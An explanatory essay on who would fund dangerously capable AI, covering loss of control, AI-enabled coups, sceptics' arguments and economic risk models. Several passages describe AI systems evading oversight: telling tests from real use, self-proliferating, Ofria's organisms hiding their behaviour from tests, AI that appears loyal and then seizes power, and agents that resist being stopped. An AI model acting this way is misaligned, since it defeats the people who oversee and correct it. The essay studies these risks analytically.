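# Economic incentives for developing dangerously capable AI systems, and who would fund them

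## Dangerous capabilities and the people who could pay for them

Building the most capable AI systems takes a great deal of money, and most of the people who provide it expect something in return. This is the basis of a common doubt about the dangers of advanced AI. Customers, investors and militaries would not want a machine that might escape its owners' control or overpower them, the argument goes, and nobody will build one if nobody will pay for it. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours, argues the opposite case but addresses the doubt that if the technology were so dangerous, companies would hold back until they were confident of its safety.

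Money influences what engineers build, so the doubt that anyone would fund dangerous AI deserves a serious answer. Several different capabilities count as dangerous, and people will pay for some of them.

### What makes a capability dangerous

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause very large harm or let the system act against human control, whatever its makers intended. The definition covers what a system can do, not what it tends to do, which researchers test for separately.

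*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave an early list of nine dangerous capabilities. The definition in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes all of them except long-horizon planning. Five capabilities matter most for funding because each has obvious buyers with no bad intentions.

| Capability | What the system can do | Ordinary buyers |
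|---|---|---|
| Finding and using software flaws | Discover weaknesses in a program or network, write code that exploits them, avoid detection once inside | Companies that want to repair flaws before an attacker finds them |
| Help with weapons | Give workable instructions for building a weapon, or contribute to discoveries that make new ones possible | Drug and chemical firms, which need much of the same science |
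| Persuasion | Change what people believe, even towards falsehoods, and get them to do things they otherwise would not | Advertisers, sales departments, election campaigns |
| Long independent work | Make plans with many dependent steps, carry them out and adapt to obstacles | Almost any employer |
| Automated AI research | Build new AI systems or improve existing ones | AI developers themselves |

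The danger of automated AI research is indirect. Amazon's safety framework, quoted in *Unmitigated?*, treats it as a risk because it could speed up the development of models with other dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, reasons the same way in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wants compulsory outside testing of powerful models in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate those three.

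Other items on the list matter mainly because they would help a system escape supervision. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to tell whether people are testing it or using it for real. Self-proliferation is its ability to copy itself elsewhere and earn the money to keep the copies running. Customers seem unlikely to ask for self-proliferation. Demand for situational awareness is more plausible because, as 80,000 Hours points out, a system that understands its own circumstances poorly needs a person on hand whenever something unexpected happens, which costs money.

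Shevlane and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage when they wrote "very large". California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law available in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic risk": more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The law applies to frontier developers, a term that generally means companies or state projects that build the most capable general AI models. The statute defines them by whether their models took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train.

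### Loss of control and forced submission

Talk of AI "taking over" runs together two situations that differ in who gives the orders.

In a loss of control, people can no longer correct, stop or direct the system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, defines the term in nearly the same way. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. These differences matter, and Apollo Research, in *All Governances Papers*, complains that laws and company policies now use the phrase without a shared understanding of what it means.

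Bengio and colleagues list the conditions that would all have to hold for the scenario to occur. The system needs abilities that could undermine human control and a tendency to use them that way, and people have to deploy it with enough access to do damage. The usual explanation for the tendency is misalignment, which means that the system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. This can happen without malice. In one experiment that the report describes, researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a different aim from the one its trainers intended, and they could not see the difference during training because the coin never moved.

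Not every powerful system carries this risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that outperforms any human driver. The car would have plenty of autonomy and intelligence but a negligible chance of escaping control, because it can only drive. Systems that combine autonomy, intelligence and generality are the hardest to control, so much of the risk depends on whether buyers would settle for narrow systems.

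Forced submission is the use of AI by one group to make other people obey. The AI may fully obey the person in command throughout. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, explains that this would be new because even a dictator today depends on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. If machines that obey one leader could replace these people, that check would disappear. Amodei gives the example of a fully automated drone army, which could carry out unlawful orders that trained human soldiers would be more likely to resist.

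Solving misalignment would not stop someone from using AI to seize power, and might make it easier, since a would-be ruler needs systems that will obey him. The two dangers can also occur in sequence. Forethought considers a case in which a leader stages a coup with AI systems that only appear loyal, and the coup succeeds for a while before the systems take power from the leader.

Official rules give more weight to loss of control than to concentration of power. The European code specifies four risks: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. It mentions "concentration of power" only in a longer list of examples for companies to draw on. The Californian statute excludes lawful activity of the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

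A loss of control offers almost nothing to the person who paid for the system. Bengio and colleagues mention possible exceptions, such as people who act from malice or who believe that AI ought to be free of human control, but it is very uncertain how many such people exist and whether they could direct a powerful system. Forced submission offers a great deal to whoever gives the orders, so there is much less doubt about who would pay for it.

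### Danger as the purchase and danger as a by-product

By-product danger is danger that comes with an ability bought for another purpose. People buy cars to get to work, for example, but a car's weight and speed also make it able to kill a pedestrian. The danger of rat poison is not a by-product, because buyers pay for its toxicity and the product would be worthless without it.

Some buyers want a product because it is dangerous, and others want it despite the danger. One way to tell them apart is to ask what they would pay if the product were harmless but otherwise unchanged. A householder would pay nothing for harmless poison, but a driver would pay as much as before, perhaps more, for a car that could not hurt anyone. A gang that wants software for extortion is like the householder, and an accounting firm that wants its invoices processed is like the driver. Armed forces are partly like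 both, because they pay for weapons that endanger an enemy but would pay less for one that might also harm their own side.

It may be impossible to remove an AI system's dangerous capabilities while keeping everything else the same. Shevlane and colleagues warned that developers could end up with models skilled in deception, cyber offence or weapons design without having sought those skills, because general training produces useful and harmful abilities together. Engineers can try to remove the harmful ones afterwards through machine unlearning, which suppresses what a model can do in a chosen area. The Singapore Consensus says that this makes models safer but also removes some good uses of the suppressed abilities. A buyer who merely tolerates the danger may then have to choose between a safer product and a more useful one.

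### Who the funders are and what they get

A funder is anyone whose money pays for development, and customers are the most familiar kind. They pay for finished work, and *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons why they might pay more for systems that act with less supervision. Such systems need fewer people to instruct them, so the work is cheaper. They also choose their own methods, so they may find solutions that no person would have thought of. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which looked like a mistake but helped to beat a world champion. Letting systems choose their own methods also makes their behaviour harder to foresee.

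Shareholders buy a part of a company's future profits, so their potential gains are unlimited, but they can lose only what they invested. Lenders get at most their money back with interest, however well the company does, so in principle they should worry more about ruin than shareholders do.

Armed forces pay for AI that gives them an advantage over an enemy. Other state bodies want it for policing, intelligence, cheaper administration and economic growth. Prestige is another motive, and Chan and colleagues note that a country may show off scientific achievements as proof of what its state can do. Leaders may also want something that their institution does not. Forethought argues that heads of state and company executives have everyday reasons to prefer AI that obeys them personally, whether or not they plan to seize power.

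Philanthropists pay to advance a cause, such as scientific progress or AI safety, and get no financial return. A donor who fears careless developers may have reason to fund a careful one. Criminals pay to make money or cause damage. Bengio and colleagues report that people already use AI systems for scams, fraud and blackmail. Almost no criminal group can afford to train a leading model, though, so criminals presumably pay for access to models that others have built, or to adapt them.

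### Why research finds funding

A firm pays for research when it expects to capture enough of the value to cover the cost. But knowledge leaks, rivals copy, and much of the gain goes to customers because competition lowers prices. *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gave the classic account of why a market left to itself will therefore tend to spend too little on invention. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the postwar period kept about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from their innovations, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary from the American National Bureau of Economic Research.

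Private money for AI need not be scarce, because a small share of an enormous sum can still repay an enormous investment, and because investors act on expectations that may be wrong. Nordhaus gave an example from the internet boom. Between 1995 and 2000, investors bid up the value of "new economy" firms by an amount that would have made sense if the founders could keep about 90 percent of the surplus they created, some forty times the historical share.

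An externality is a cost that a decision puts on people who had no part in it and receive no compensation. In a hypothetical example, a project costs a firm $10 billion and would bring the world $300 billion in benefits, of which the firm expects to keep a tenth. The project also has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that does $50 trillion of damage. The firm is worth $1 trillion and cannot lose more than that. Its expected gain is $30 billion, less $10 billion in costs and another $10 billion for the 1 percent chance of ruin, which leaves an expected profit of $10 billion. For everyone together, including the firm, the expected loss is $210 billion. Market discipline, the pressure from customers, prices, lawsuits and investors to keep products under control, may push some of the external cost back onto the firm.

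Funders care about when a catastrophe might happen as well as how large it would be. Economists describe this timing with a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet. At a steady hazard rate of 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90 percent over ten years and only about 60 percent over fifty. An investor who plans to sell after three years faces a risk of roughly 3 percent, and may leave the later risk for others to deal with.

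Military research works differently, because the state is nearly the only buyer. If a company developed a missile with its own money, the state could then beat the price down to little more than the cost of manufacture, so the company asks for payment before it starts. The state agrees because nobody else will provide for defence, and because it fears its rivals. A weapon's value depends on what the other side has, so a rival's progress makes a country's existing weapons less valuable. Chan and colleagues argue that if one military brought in an AI system that was not held back by the speed of human decisions, it could upset the balance of power and push others to follow in an unsafe race. Racing means developing as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise arrive first. Its opposite is pacing, which means developing more slowly on purpose so that safety work can keep up.

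General AI does not fit neatly into either pattern because much of it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software for the bank can also find them for a thief or a foreign army. Ordinary customers may therefore pay most of the cost of developing an ability that a military buyer or a criminal can use without having to finance it alone.

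Whether the original doubt is justified depends on whether anyone would pay more for a system because it is dangerous, whether developers can sell the abilities ordinary buyers want without the dangerous ones, and whether funders stop paying when they know about the danger.

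## Arguments about whether anyone would knowingly build dangerous AI

Computer scientists, philosophers and an economist have all given reasons to doubt that anyone would fund dangerous AI. Their reasons differ, so answering one may not answer another. Nearly all of their arguments concern loss of control, and they apply much less to forced submission, where the buyer wants a system that does exactly as he says.

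### Why poor control is bad for business

The computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan make the most developed commercial argument. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They expect AI to keep getting more capable, with no fixed ceiling, but they distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. A company can buy a very capable system and still give it access only to what its task requires, a rule known in computer security as least privilege. Auditors can test the system before release, monitoring software can alert a person when it behaves oddly, and a circuit breaker can halt it once it crosses a preset limit. These controls don't require a person to approve every action.

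Kapoor and Narayanan point to fields where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how fast makers could expand road testing. To predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, most organisations still use simple statistical methods that are decades old. The software company Epic sold hospitals a more ambitious tool for predicting sepsis, which looked accurate in internal checks. In practice it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. This example supports both sides of the argument, since hospitals were using the tool when it failed.

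They also compare AI accidents to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not power stations, because the people near an accident suffer from it and turn against the industry. These writers acknowledge that their argument does not cover military AI.

Some people who worry about dangerous AI accept much of this. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) reasons that if engineers could not stop house-cleaning robots from killing people's cats, the likely result would be unprofitable robots rather than many dead cats. He also cites Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes cost it an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

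He replies that commercial pressure removes only the faults that buyers can see. A system might work well in every test and for a long time afterwards, then seek power in a situation that its developers did not foresee. Such a system need not make many errors, so a buyer who checks only for errors would keep using it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that the two looked at the most careful buyers, while the least careful ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals still have no good AI tool for sepsis, but 76 percent of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, largely without their institutions' involvement. When an update led the chatbot Grok to call itself "MechaHitler" and post abuse for hours, its owner took it down briefly, and millions of people went on using it. These examples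 show careless adoption more than loss of control, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still decides on the treatment.

A stronger point in the same reply is that developers are among the most important users of their own models. They can use a new model for AI research before it has any customers, with little regulation to slow them down. Developers still have reason to avoid errors in their own research, but nobody else can complain about the model's faults because outside customers never encounter them.

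Kapoor and Narayanan concede that if a person has to approve every decision, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and either the person starts approving decisions without scrutiny or a less safe product outcompetes the supervised one. They therefore favour cheaper kinds of control. Their argument implies that buyers will pay for control only until it costs more than the errors it prevents, counting only the errors that hurt the buyers themselves.

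### Whether developers would select for obedience

Another argument for doubt is that engineers have too much sense to build dangerous AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in 2018 that the usual fears assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, writing with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in 2019, argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence, so a machine would have it only if someone built it in. Carlsmith names both among the critics he had in mind.

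One objection to LeCun's point is that AI systems also go through a kind of selection, in which developers keep the versions that do well and drop the rest. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this process will give AI systems the drives of evolved animals, including self-preservation, dominance and the accumulation of resources.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, answer that AI development is more like animal breeding than evolution in the wild. People chose which of the wolf's descendants to keep, and developers likewise decide which systems to copy. They can select for docility, obedience and a lack of aggression. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may count as natural selection in a minimal sense, but argue that the more foresight people bring to it, the less reason there is to expect selfish machines, even in a ruthless market.

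In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, one that works in computers as well as in living things. He is more sceptical of the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system would protect itself because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." He says this claim makes contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he adds that the outcome of selection depends on what it favours and who controls reproduction. His reassurance therefore holds only as long as people choose which AI systems get copied, rather than the systems spreading by themselves.

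Even while people do the selecting, they can select only for what they observe. The computer scientist Charles Ofria discovered this with simulated organisms, in an experiment that Carlsmith recounts. To stop the organisms from replicating too fast, Ofria paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When he randomised the test inputs to make the environment harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some of them escaped deletion.

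Ofria had complete control over reproduction and knew exactly which trait he wanted. His organisms were also far simpler than a modern AI system and had no understanding of what he was doing. However, he did catch the problem, and a toy simulation cannot show how often developers would miss a similar one.

Buyers also want traits other than docility. People bred some dogs to herd sheep and others to guard a yard and attack strangers. Similarly, a company may want an AI agent that does not give up when it meets an obstacle. That persistence can be hard to distinguish from resistance to control until someone tries to stop the agent.

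### Whether economic value would keep the peace

The economist Joshua Gans argues that a superintelligent AI system would be dangerous only if it stopped being worth having. He wrote this after a conference on the economics of advanced AI, where quite a few people thought there was a good chance that such a system would kill everyone. In the scenario that worried them, the system kills people because they threaten its existence. Gans observes that people are not slowing AI development, because its economic value is too high. He argues that they have no reason to threaten something so valuable to them, and that if they do not threaten it, it has no reason to kill them.

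This argument works only if self-defence is the system's one motive. Carlsmith has the broader worry that, because power helps with almost any objective, a system with the wrong objective might take control of money, computers or infrastructure from people who had never threatened it. People can also value AI in general without valuing each particular system. A company that earns billions from its models will still retrain one that misbehaves, or replace it with a better one. If the model had aims of its own, retraining or replacing it would interfere with them.

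Gans's argument is also about killing, but people can lose control of a machine that never harms them. A society that depended on a machine too valuable to switch off might be safe from it and still have no say over it. When others asked whether he would be content under the rule of a superintelligent AI, Gans answered, "have you seen those humans?" On funding, he starts from the same belief as the people he criticises, that the money at stake is too great for anyone to stop.

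### Carlsmith's flammable tables

One premise of Carlsmith's argument is that people will have strong incentives to build systems with three properties. Such a system outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It uses a model of the world to make plans and carry them out. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that model is good enough to represent what the system would gain by having power over people.

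He explains what he means by "incentive" with an example about tables. Suppose people will pay a lot for tables, and flammable wood is the only material available, or the cheapest. Then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even if every customer would pay as much or more for a fire-resistant one. The customers' preference for a safer table makes no difference unless someone can supply one at a price they accept.

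Carlsmith gives three reasons why strategic planners may be like flammable tables:

- They are useful. Selling a product, running an experiment and winning a war all involve working out which actions lead to which results, and then acting on the answer.
- They may be the cheapest thing to build. Training one general system and adapting it to many jobs could cost less than designing a separate tool for each, even where a simple tool would do.
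- They may appear unasked. A model that learns from huge amounts of internet text is likely to pick up a good deal about its own situation, and developers would find this hard to prevent.

He relies mainly on the argument that these systems would be useful, and says he would take substantial comfort from finding that other kinds of system could do the same work. He takes that possibility seriously, because translation and protein classification do not seem to require strategic planning. People have often assumed that a machine would need some human ability to do a human task, and he thinks such assumptions have a poor record.

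A company could also divide the work among several simpler programs. In Carlsmith's example, four programs together replace a chief executive. One predicts how a plan would affect earnings, another generates plans that should raise them, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth breaks the chosen plan into tasks. No single program plans strategically, but the combination does. People could take over some of the steps, which would give them a check on the rest, but as the programs got faster, the company would be tempted to remove the people who slowed it down.

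When Carlsmith wrote this in 2021, it was unclear whether the best language models planned at all. Companies now sell AI agents for long independent work. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues criticised Google for withholding the instructions, code and logs that outsiders would need to check the claim, but they accepted it as further evidence that agents can do some kinds of work for very long periods with little or no human help. Demand for AI that can plan is now hard to deny, even for people who doubt the larger worry.

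The analogy is weaker on the supply side. Fire-resistant tables exist, and a buyer has good reason to look for one because he loses his own house if his table burns. Carlsmith's example explains why people would pay for dangerous AI if they had no equally good alternative. Whether they will have one depends on how closely useful and dangerous abilities are linked, which researchers can test.

### Why people might accept a danger they know about

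Buyers might use a dangerous AI system even if they knew about the danger. Carlsmith imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees more intelligent than people. The chimps live in a laboratory, where they will design vaccines, cancer treatments or military strategies in return for food and entertainment. They do not care about helping humans, and in some circumstances they would take power if it got them more of what they like. Carlsmith argues that in a pandemic there would be great pressure to ask them for a vaccine, and that those who refused to use the chimps would lose elections, customers or wars to those who used them.

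AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by Katja Grace, gives two reasons why such people need not be reckless or wicked. One is that most of the harm from a catastrophe falls on others. The paper describes a person who can use an AI lawyer for $100 or a human lawyer for $10,000. He believes that the AI lawyer has bad motives and that moving resources to such systems is gradually disempowering humanity, and he cares about this. But his own case adds very little to the problem, and he is not willing to pay another $9,900 to avoid adding to it.

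In her other example, a person must either deploy the largest model so far or try to call off the project. He believes that models will threaten humanity's existence at some size, and he thinks there is a 1 percent chance that this one is large enough. Calling it off would badly damage his career. He values humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as his career. A 1 percent chance of losing that future therefore matters less to him than losing a tenth of his career, and calling off the project would do more damage than that, so he deploys the model. If calling it off would end his career, he would do so only if he valued humanity's future more than a hundred times as much as his career.

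Many people would say they value humanity's survival far more highly than that. Grace responds that their actions suggest otherwise, since people rarely give much of their wealth to poorer strangers who would benefit more from it. Grace also notes that many people say they do not care about humanity's long-run existence for its own sake.

Her second reason is that holding back may not prevent the harm. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that someone else will deploy an equally dangerous model. Calling off the project then lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, and the same person would have to value humanity's future at a thousand times their career to justify stopping. Everyone can reason like this at once, including people who would have stopped if the decision had been theirs alone. The excuse is sometimes false, because a rival may be further behind than it seems or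 may be going ahead only because it expects everyone else to.

Grace limits her argument to cases where the harm is only a risk, or is far enough away that it does not wipe out the benefit.

Someone might knowingly build a dangerous AI system if the harm is distant, even if it is certain. For example, an AI system that mines coal aggressively might serve a mining company well for years before it gained enough control to mine on a destructive scale. People might also accept a small chance of immediate harm. Carlsmith points out that people have risked their lives for personal power, military victory, ideology and scientific discovery, so a risk of death does not by itself deter everyone.

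If the harm is both likely and soon, most of the argument fails. An investor would probably not live to spend the profits, and although others would bear most of the harm, his own share would include his life and his family. The belief that someone else will build the system anyway also becomes a poor reason to go ahead. Someone who thought a rival was about to build a machine that would kill everyone would gain nothing by building it first, and would have every reason to stop the rival.

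The sceptics are right that hardly anyone would fund a machine that everyone expects to escape soon and kill its owners, apart from the few who want that result. But the danger may never be that obvious in advance, and the people who decide will disagree about it. Suppose ten developers can each build a system that is in fact dangerous, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly thinking its system is safe and releasing it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one release is about 65 percent. Developers who share methods and tests would tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers that figure but makes it more likely that several are wrong together.

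### Harm without a dangerous purchase

Gradual disempowerment is a loss of human control through many small decisions, none of which is very dangerous alone. Hiring the AI lawyer is one of them. The motives that Chan and colleagues describe for building more independent systems are enough to lead people to make the others, even if nobody wants the system to escape: cheaper work, solutions that no human would have found, military advantage and scientific prestige.

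An insurance company, for example, might let an AI system draft its letters, then settle small claims, and eventually all claims. It keeps a few employees to check the results, but they are slow and nearly always agree with the system, so the company replaces them with a second AI system. Each step saves money without measurably raising the chance of a catastrophe. After some years nobody at the company knows how to settle a claim, and its lawyers, suppliers and competitors have made the same changes.

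This matters for control because companies and governments listen to people partly because they need workers who turn up, officials who carry out orders and specialists who understand how things run. If AI systems did all of that, owners and voters would keep their legal rights but would depend on the systems to tell them what was happening and to act on their wishes. Carlsmith adds that many small failures could combine into a catastrophe that no single system caused, and that misaligned systems might more easily use an automated economy for their own ends than one that relied on people.

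Market discipline offers little protection here, because every buyer gets a product that works. But a slow change gives people time to notice it, and governments have dealt before with harms that build up from many small purchases, including some kinds of air pollution. However, instruments can measure air pollution, and nobody has a comparable way to measure whether an institution could still overrule its machines.

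The argument also needs a reason why dependence would lead to a loss of control. Modern cities would collapse without electricity, but they have not lost control of the power grid, because the grid has no aims of its own. Disempowerment becomes a serious danger if the AI systems' aims conflict with those of the people who rely on them, or if a few people use the systems against everyone else.

### When the buyer wants obedience

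A would-be ruler wants AI that obeys him and would pay more for AI that obeys more reliably. The argument that nobody wants uncontrollable AI therefore does not address the fear that such a ruler could use AI to force people to submit.

The other sceptical arguments are not reassuring either. If developers select AI systems for docility, they produce just what a would-be ruler needs. If economic value prevents conflict between an AI system and the people who profit from it, it may also prevent conflict between a ruler and his AI systems without protecting the people he rules.

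Forethought argues that the people most likely to attempt a coup with AI are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that they could succeed even in an established democracy. They would need systems better than the top human experts at tasks such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence.

A leader could make a workforce of AI systems loyal to himself alone. A head of state could pay for this from the public budget and give respectable reasons for it, such as protection against foreign spies or disobedient officials.

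Someone could also build an AI system that seems to serve its users but is secretly loyal to somebody else. If the system were later used in a coup, the customers who bought it, believing it obeyed them, would have helped fund the coup without knowing it.

Finally, a few people could gain exclusive access to abilities that make a coup possible. This might need no extra money, because ordinary investors have already paid to train the model, and only the developer has it until release.

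One objection to this argument is that a would-be ruler needs engineers and officials to set the systems up, and some of them may refuse or reveal the plan. Forethought observes that even dictators depend on other people, and this applies to him until the work is finished. Another objection is that if several developers have models of similar strength, no one group has exclusive access. Armed forces in a democracy also want systems that obey a lawful chain of command, and a parliament that controls the budget can insist on systems that refuse unlawful orders. These checks depend on someone inspecting whose orders a system will follow, and buyers who care only about whether it works may not do this.

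A would-be ruler might also hold back because AI systems that only seem loyal could turn on him. A commenter on Forethought's summary of the report pointed out that such a ruler could not easily use people to keep the systems under control while the systems seized power for him.

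## Economic models of one developer weighing profit against catastrophe

In a hypothetical example, a firm that cares only about money is worth $500 billion and expects to gain $100 billion from releasing an AI system that might cause a catastrophe. The shareholders receive the gain whatever happens later, but a catastrophe would make the firm worthless. A 20 percent chance of losing $500 billion is an expected loss of $100 billion, so the shareholders come out ahead on average at any risk below 20 percent.

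If the catastrophe would kill all 8.2 billion people alive, and each life is valued at $1 million, the loss would be $8.2 quadrillion. A gain of $100 billion would then justify a risk of at most about 0.0012 percent, or one in 82,000. The firm would accept a risk more than 16,000 times as large.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the firm because it leaves out the gains to its customers. Nordhaus estimated that postwar innovators kept only 2.2 percent of the value they created. If the firm kept the same share, the total gain to society would be about $4.5 trillion. Society's break-even risk would then rise to about 0.055 percent, still only about 1/360 of the firm's.

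### The owner's own life

The calculation so far leaves out that the owners would die too. An owner with a tenth of the shares stands to gain $10 billion and lose $50 billion. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) uses a typical value of about $10 million for an American life. Adding that to the owner's possible loss leaves the highest risk of catastrophe he would accept at almost exactly 20 percent.

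But a man with $50 billion would presumably want much more than $10 million to risk his life, since more money would hardly change how he lives. Suppose he would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of death for another $10 billion. His limit of 0.1 percent is then much closer to the limits calculated for society, at about 80 times the stricter one and about twice the more generous one. He would have to value his life at about $820 trillion to reach the stricter limit of 0.0012 percent by considering only himself.

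The sceptics therefore have a good point that fear of death could restrain an owner far more than fear of bankruptcy, but this holds only if he believes the catastrophe would reach him and the decision is his. *Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who generally favours free markets, argues that workers at AI firms gain little safety by quitting, because the firm would replace them. A reader replied that a chief executive is different because he controls the firm's spending. Most investors are more like the workers. Someone whose pension fund holds a few of the firm's shares risks his life for a trivial gain, but he has no say in the release and may not know about it.

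### Limited liability

A government could try to close the gap by making firms pay for the harm they cause. This works as long as the firm has enough money to pay. If a release has a 1 percent chance of doing $200 billion of damage, our firm faces an expected bill of $2 billion and has good reason to spend up to that much on preventing the accident. If the possible damage is $50 trillion, the expected harm is $500 billion. But the firm is worth $500 billion and can't pay more than that if the accident happens, so its expected bill is 1 percent of its value, or $5 billion.

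Limited liability protects shareholders' houses and savings from the firm's creditors and victims, so shareholders do not have to pay for damage beyond the firm's own value. Financially, they have the same reason to prevent a $500 billion accident as to prevent human extinction.

A firm with less to lose will take greater risks. A start-up worth $10 billion that expects to gain $5 billion would accept any risk of catastrophe below 50 percent. A large firm may be able to limit its losses in a similar way by putting a dangerous project into a subsidiary with few assets. Compulsory insurance would increase what victims could collect, but an insurer also cannot pay more than it has, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a claim.

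### How much risk a planner would accept

A gain of $100 billion is small for the whole world, but AI might bring much larger benefits. In *The AI Dilemma*, published in a journal in 2024, Jones asks how much danger those benefits would justify for a planner who counts everyone's welfare. The figures here come from the working paper.

In his simpler model, advanced AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, about five times the American rate over the past 150 years. The planner decides how many years to run the AI. Each year of use makes everyone about 10 percent richer permanently but also brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction.

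To compare the two, Jones expresses the value of a year of life as a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For the United States the multiple is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as:

yearly risk × value of a year of life < yearly growth

At the start, the left side is 1 percent times 6, or 6 percent. That is less than 10 percent, so the planner goes ahead. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so the multiple rises. The planner stops when the multiple reaches 10.

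How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money stops improving people's lives, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The multiple then doesn't reach 10 until people are 55 times richer, which takes 40 years. By then the planner has accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction.

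When the coefficient is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and the average American is already six sevenths of the way to it. The planner stops after 4.5 years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total extinction risk is 4 percent. When the coefficient is 3, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with a total extinction risk of 2 percent.

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, the left side starts at 12 percent and the planner never turns the AI on, whichever of these coefficients applies. Jones admits he made up both risk figures. With a coefficient of 1, the planner uses the AI for 40 years if the risk is 1 percent, but nobody can estimate the real risk precisely enough to tell 1 percent from 2 percent.

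His richer model replaces the yearly danger with a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. It also allows for medical progress that halves the ordinary death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table gives the highest chance of extinction the planner would accept. "Unlimited wealth" means consumption becomes infinite at once, an extreme case that some economists call a singularity.

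| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If wellbeing has a ceiling, even infinite wealth justifies little more risk than fast growth does. Longer lives justify much more risk, because the planner is then risking years of life to gain more years of life. Caring more about the distant future does not always make the planner more careful. In one of Jones's cases with infinite wealth, a planner who hardly discounts the future would accept a risk of about 90 percent to halve the death rate, because so many future people would live longer.

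Jones leaves out safety research, which might lower the risk while people waited. His planner also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people would think the first much worse because nobody would be left to recover, so they would want lower limits than his.

His results weaken the inference, which critics of AI companies might draw, that only a selfish or reckless person would fund something that might kill everyone. Someone who is neither could be willing to fund it if the benefits were large enough and widely shared. But the planner accepts the danger to benefit everyone, while a firm would accept it for its own gain.

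The same formula gives a rough value for the rich owner's life. Suppose he consumes $40 million a year, a thousand times the American average, and expects to live another 40 years. Those years are worth about $20 billion to him if his coefficient is 1, and about $11 trillion if it is 2. Adding these amounts to his possible loss in the invented example lowers his limit from 20 percent to about 14 percent if his coefficient is 1, and to about 0.09 percent if it is 2. So fear of death might restrain him a little or a great deal, depending on how much he still enjoys getting richer.

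### Waiting to learn about the danger

Unlike Jones's model, in which the planner never learns more about the risk, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies a society that does learn more. Every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some sectors will be unable to switch back.

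An example of this starts with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average, half the sectors using the technology cannot give it up, and the yearly damage in each is one to five times what the sector produces. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming has fallen to about 8 percent. It is therefore better to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add the others as confidence grows. If the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 percent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years.

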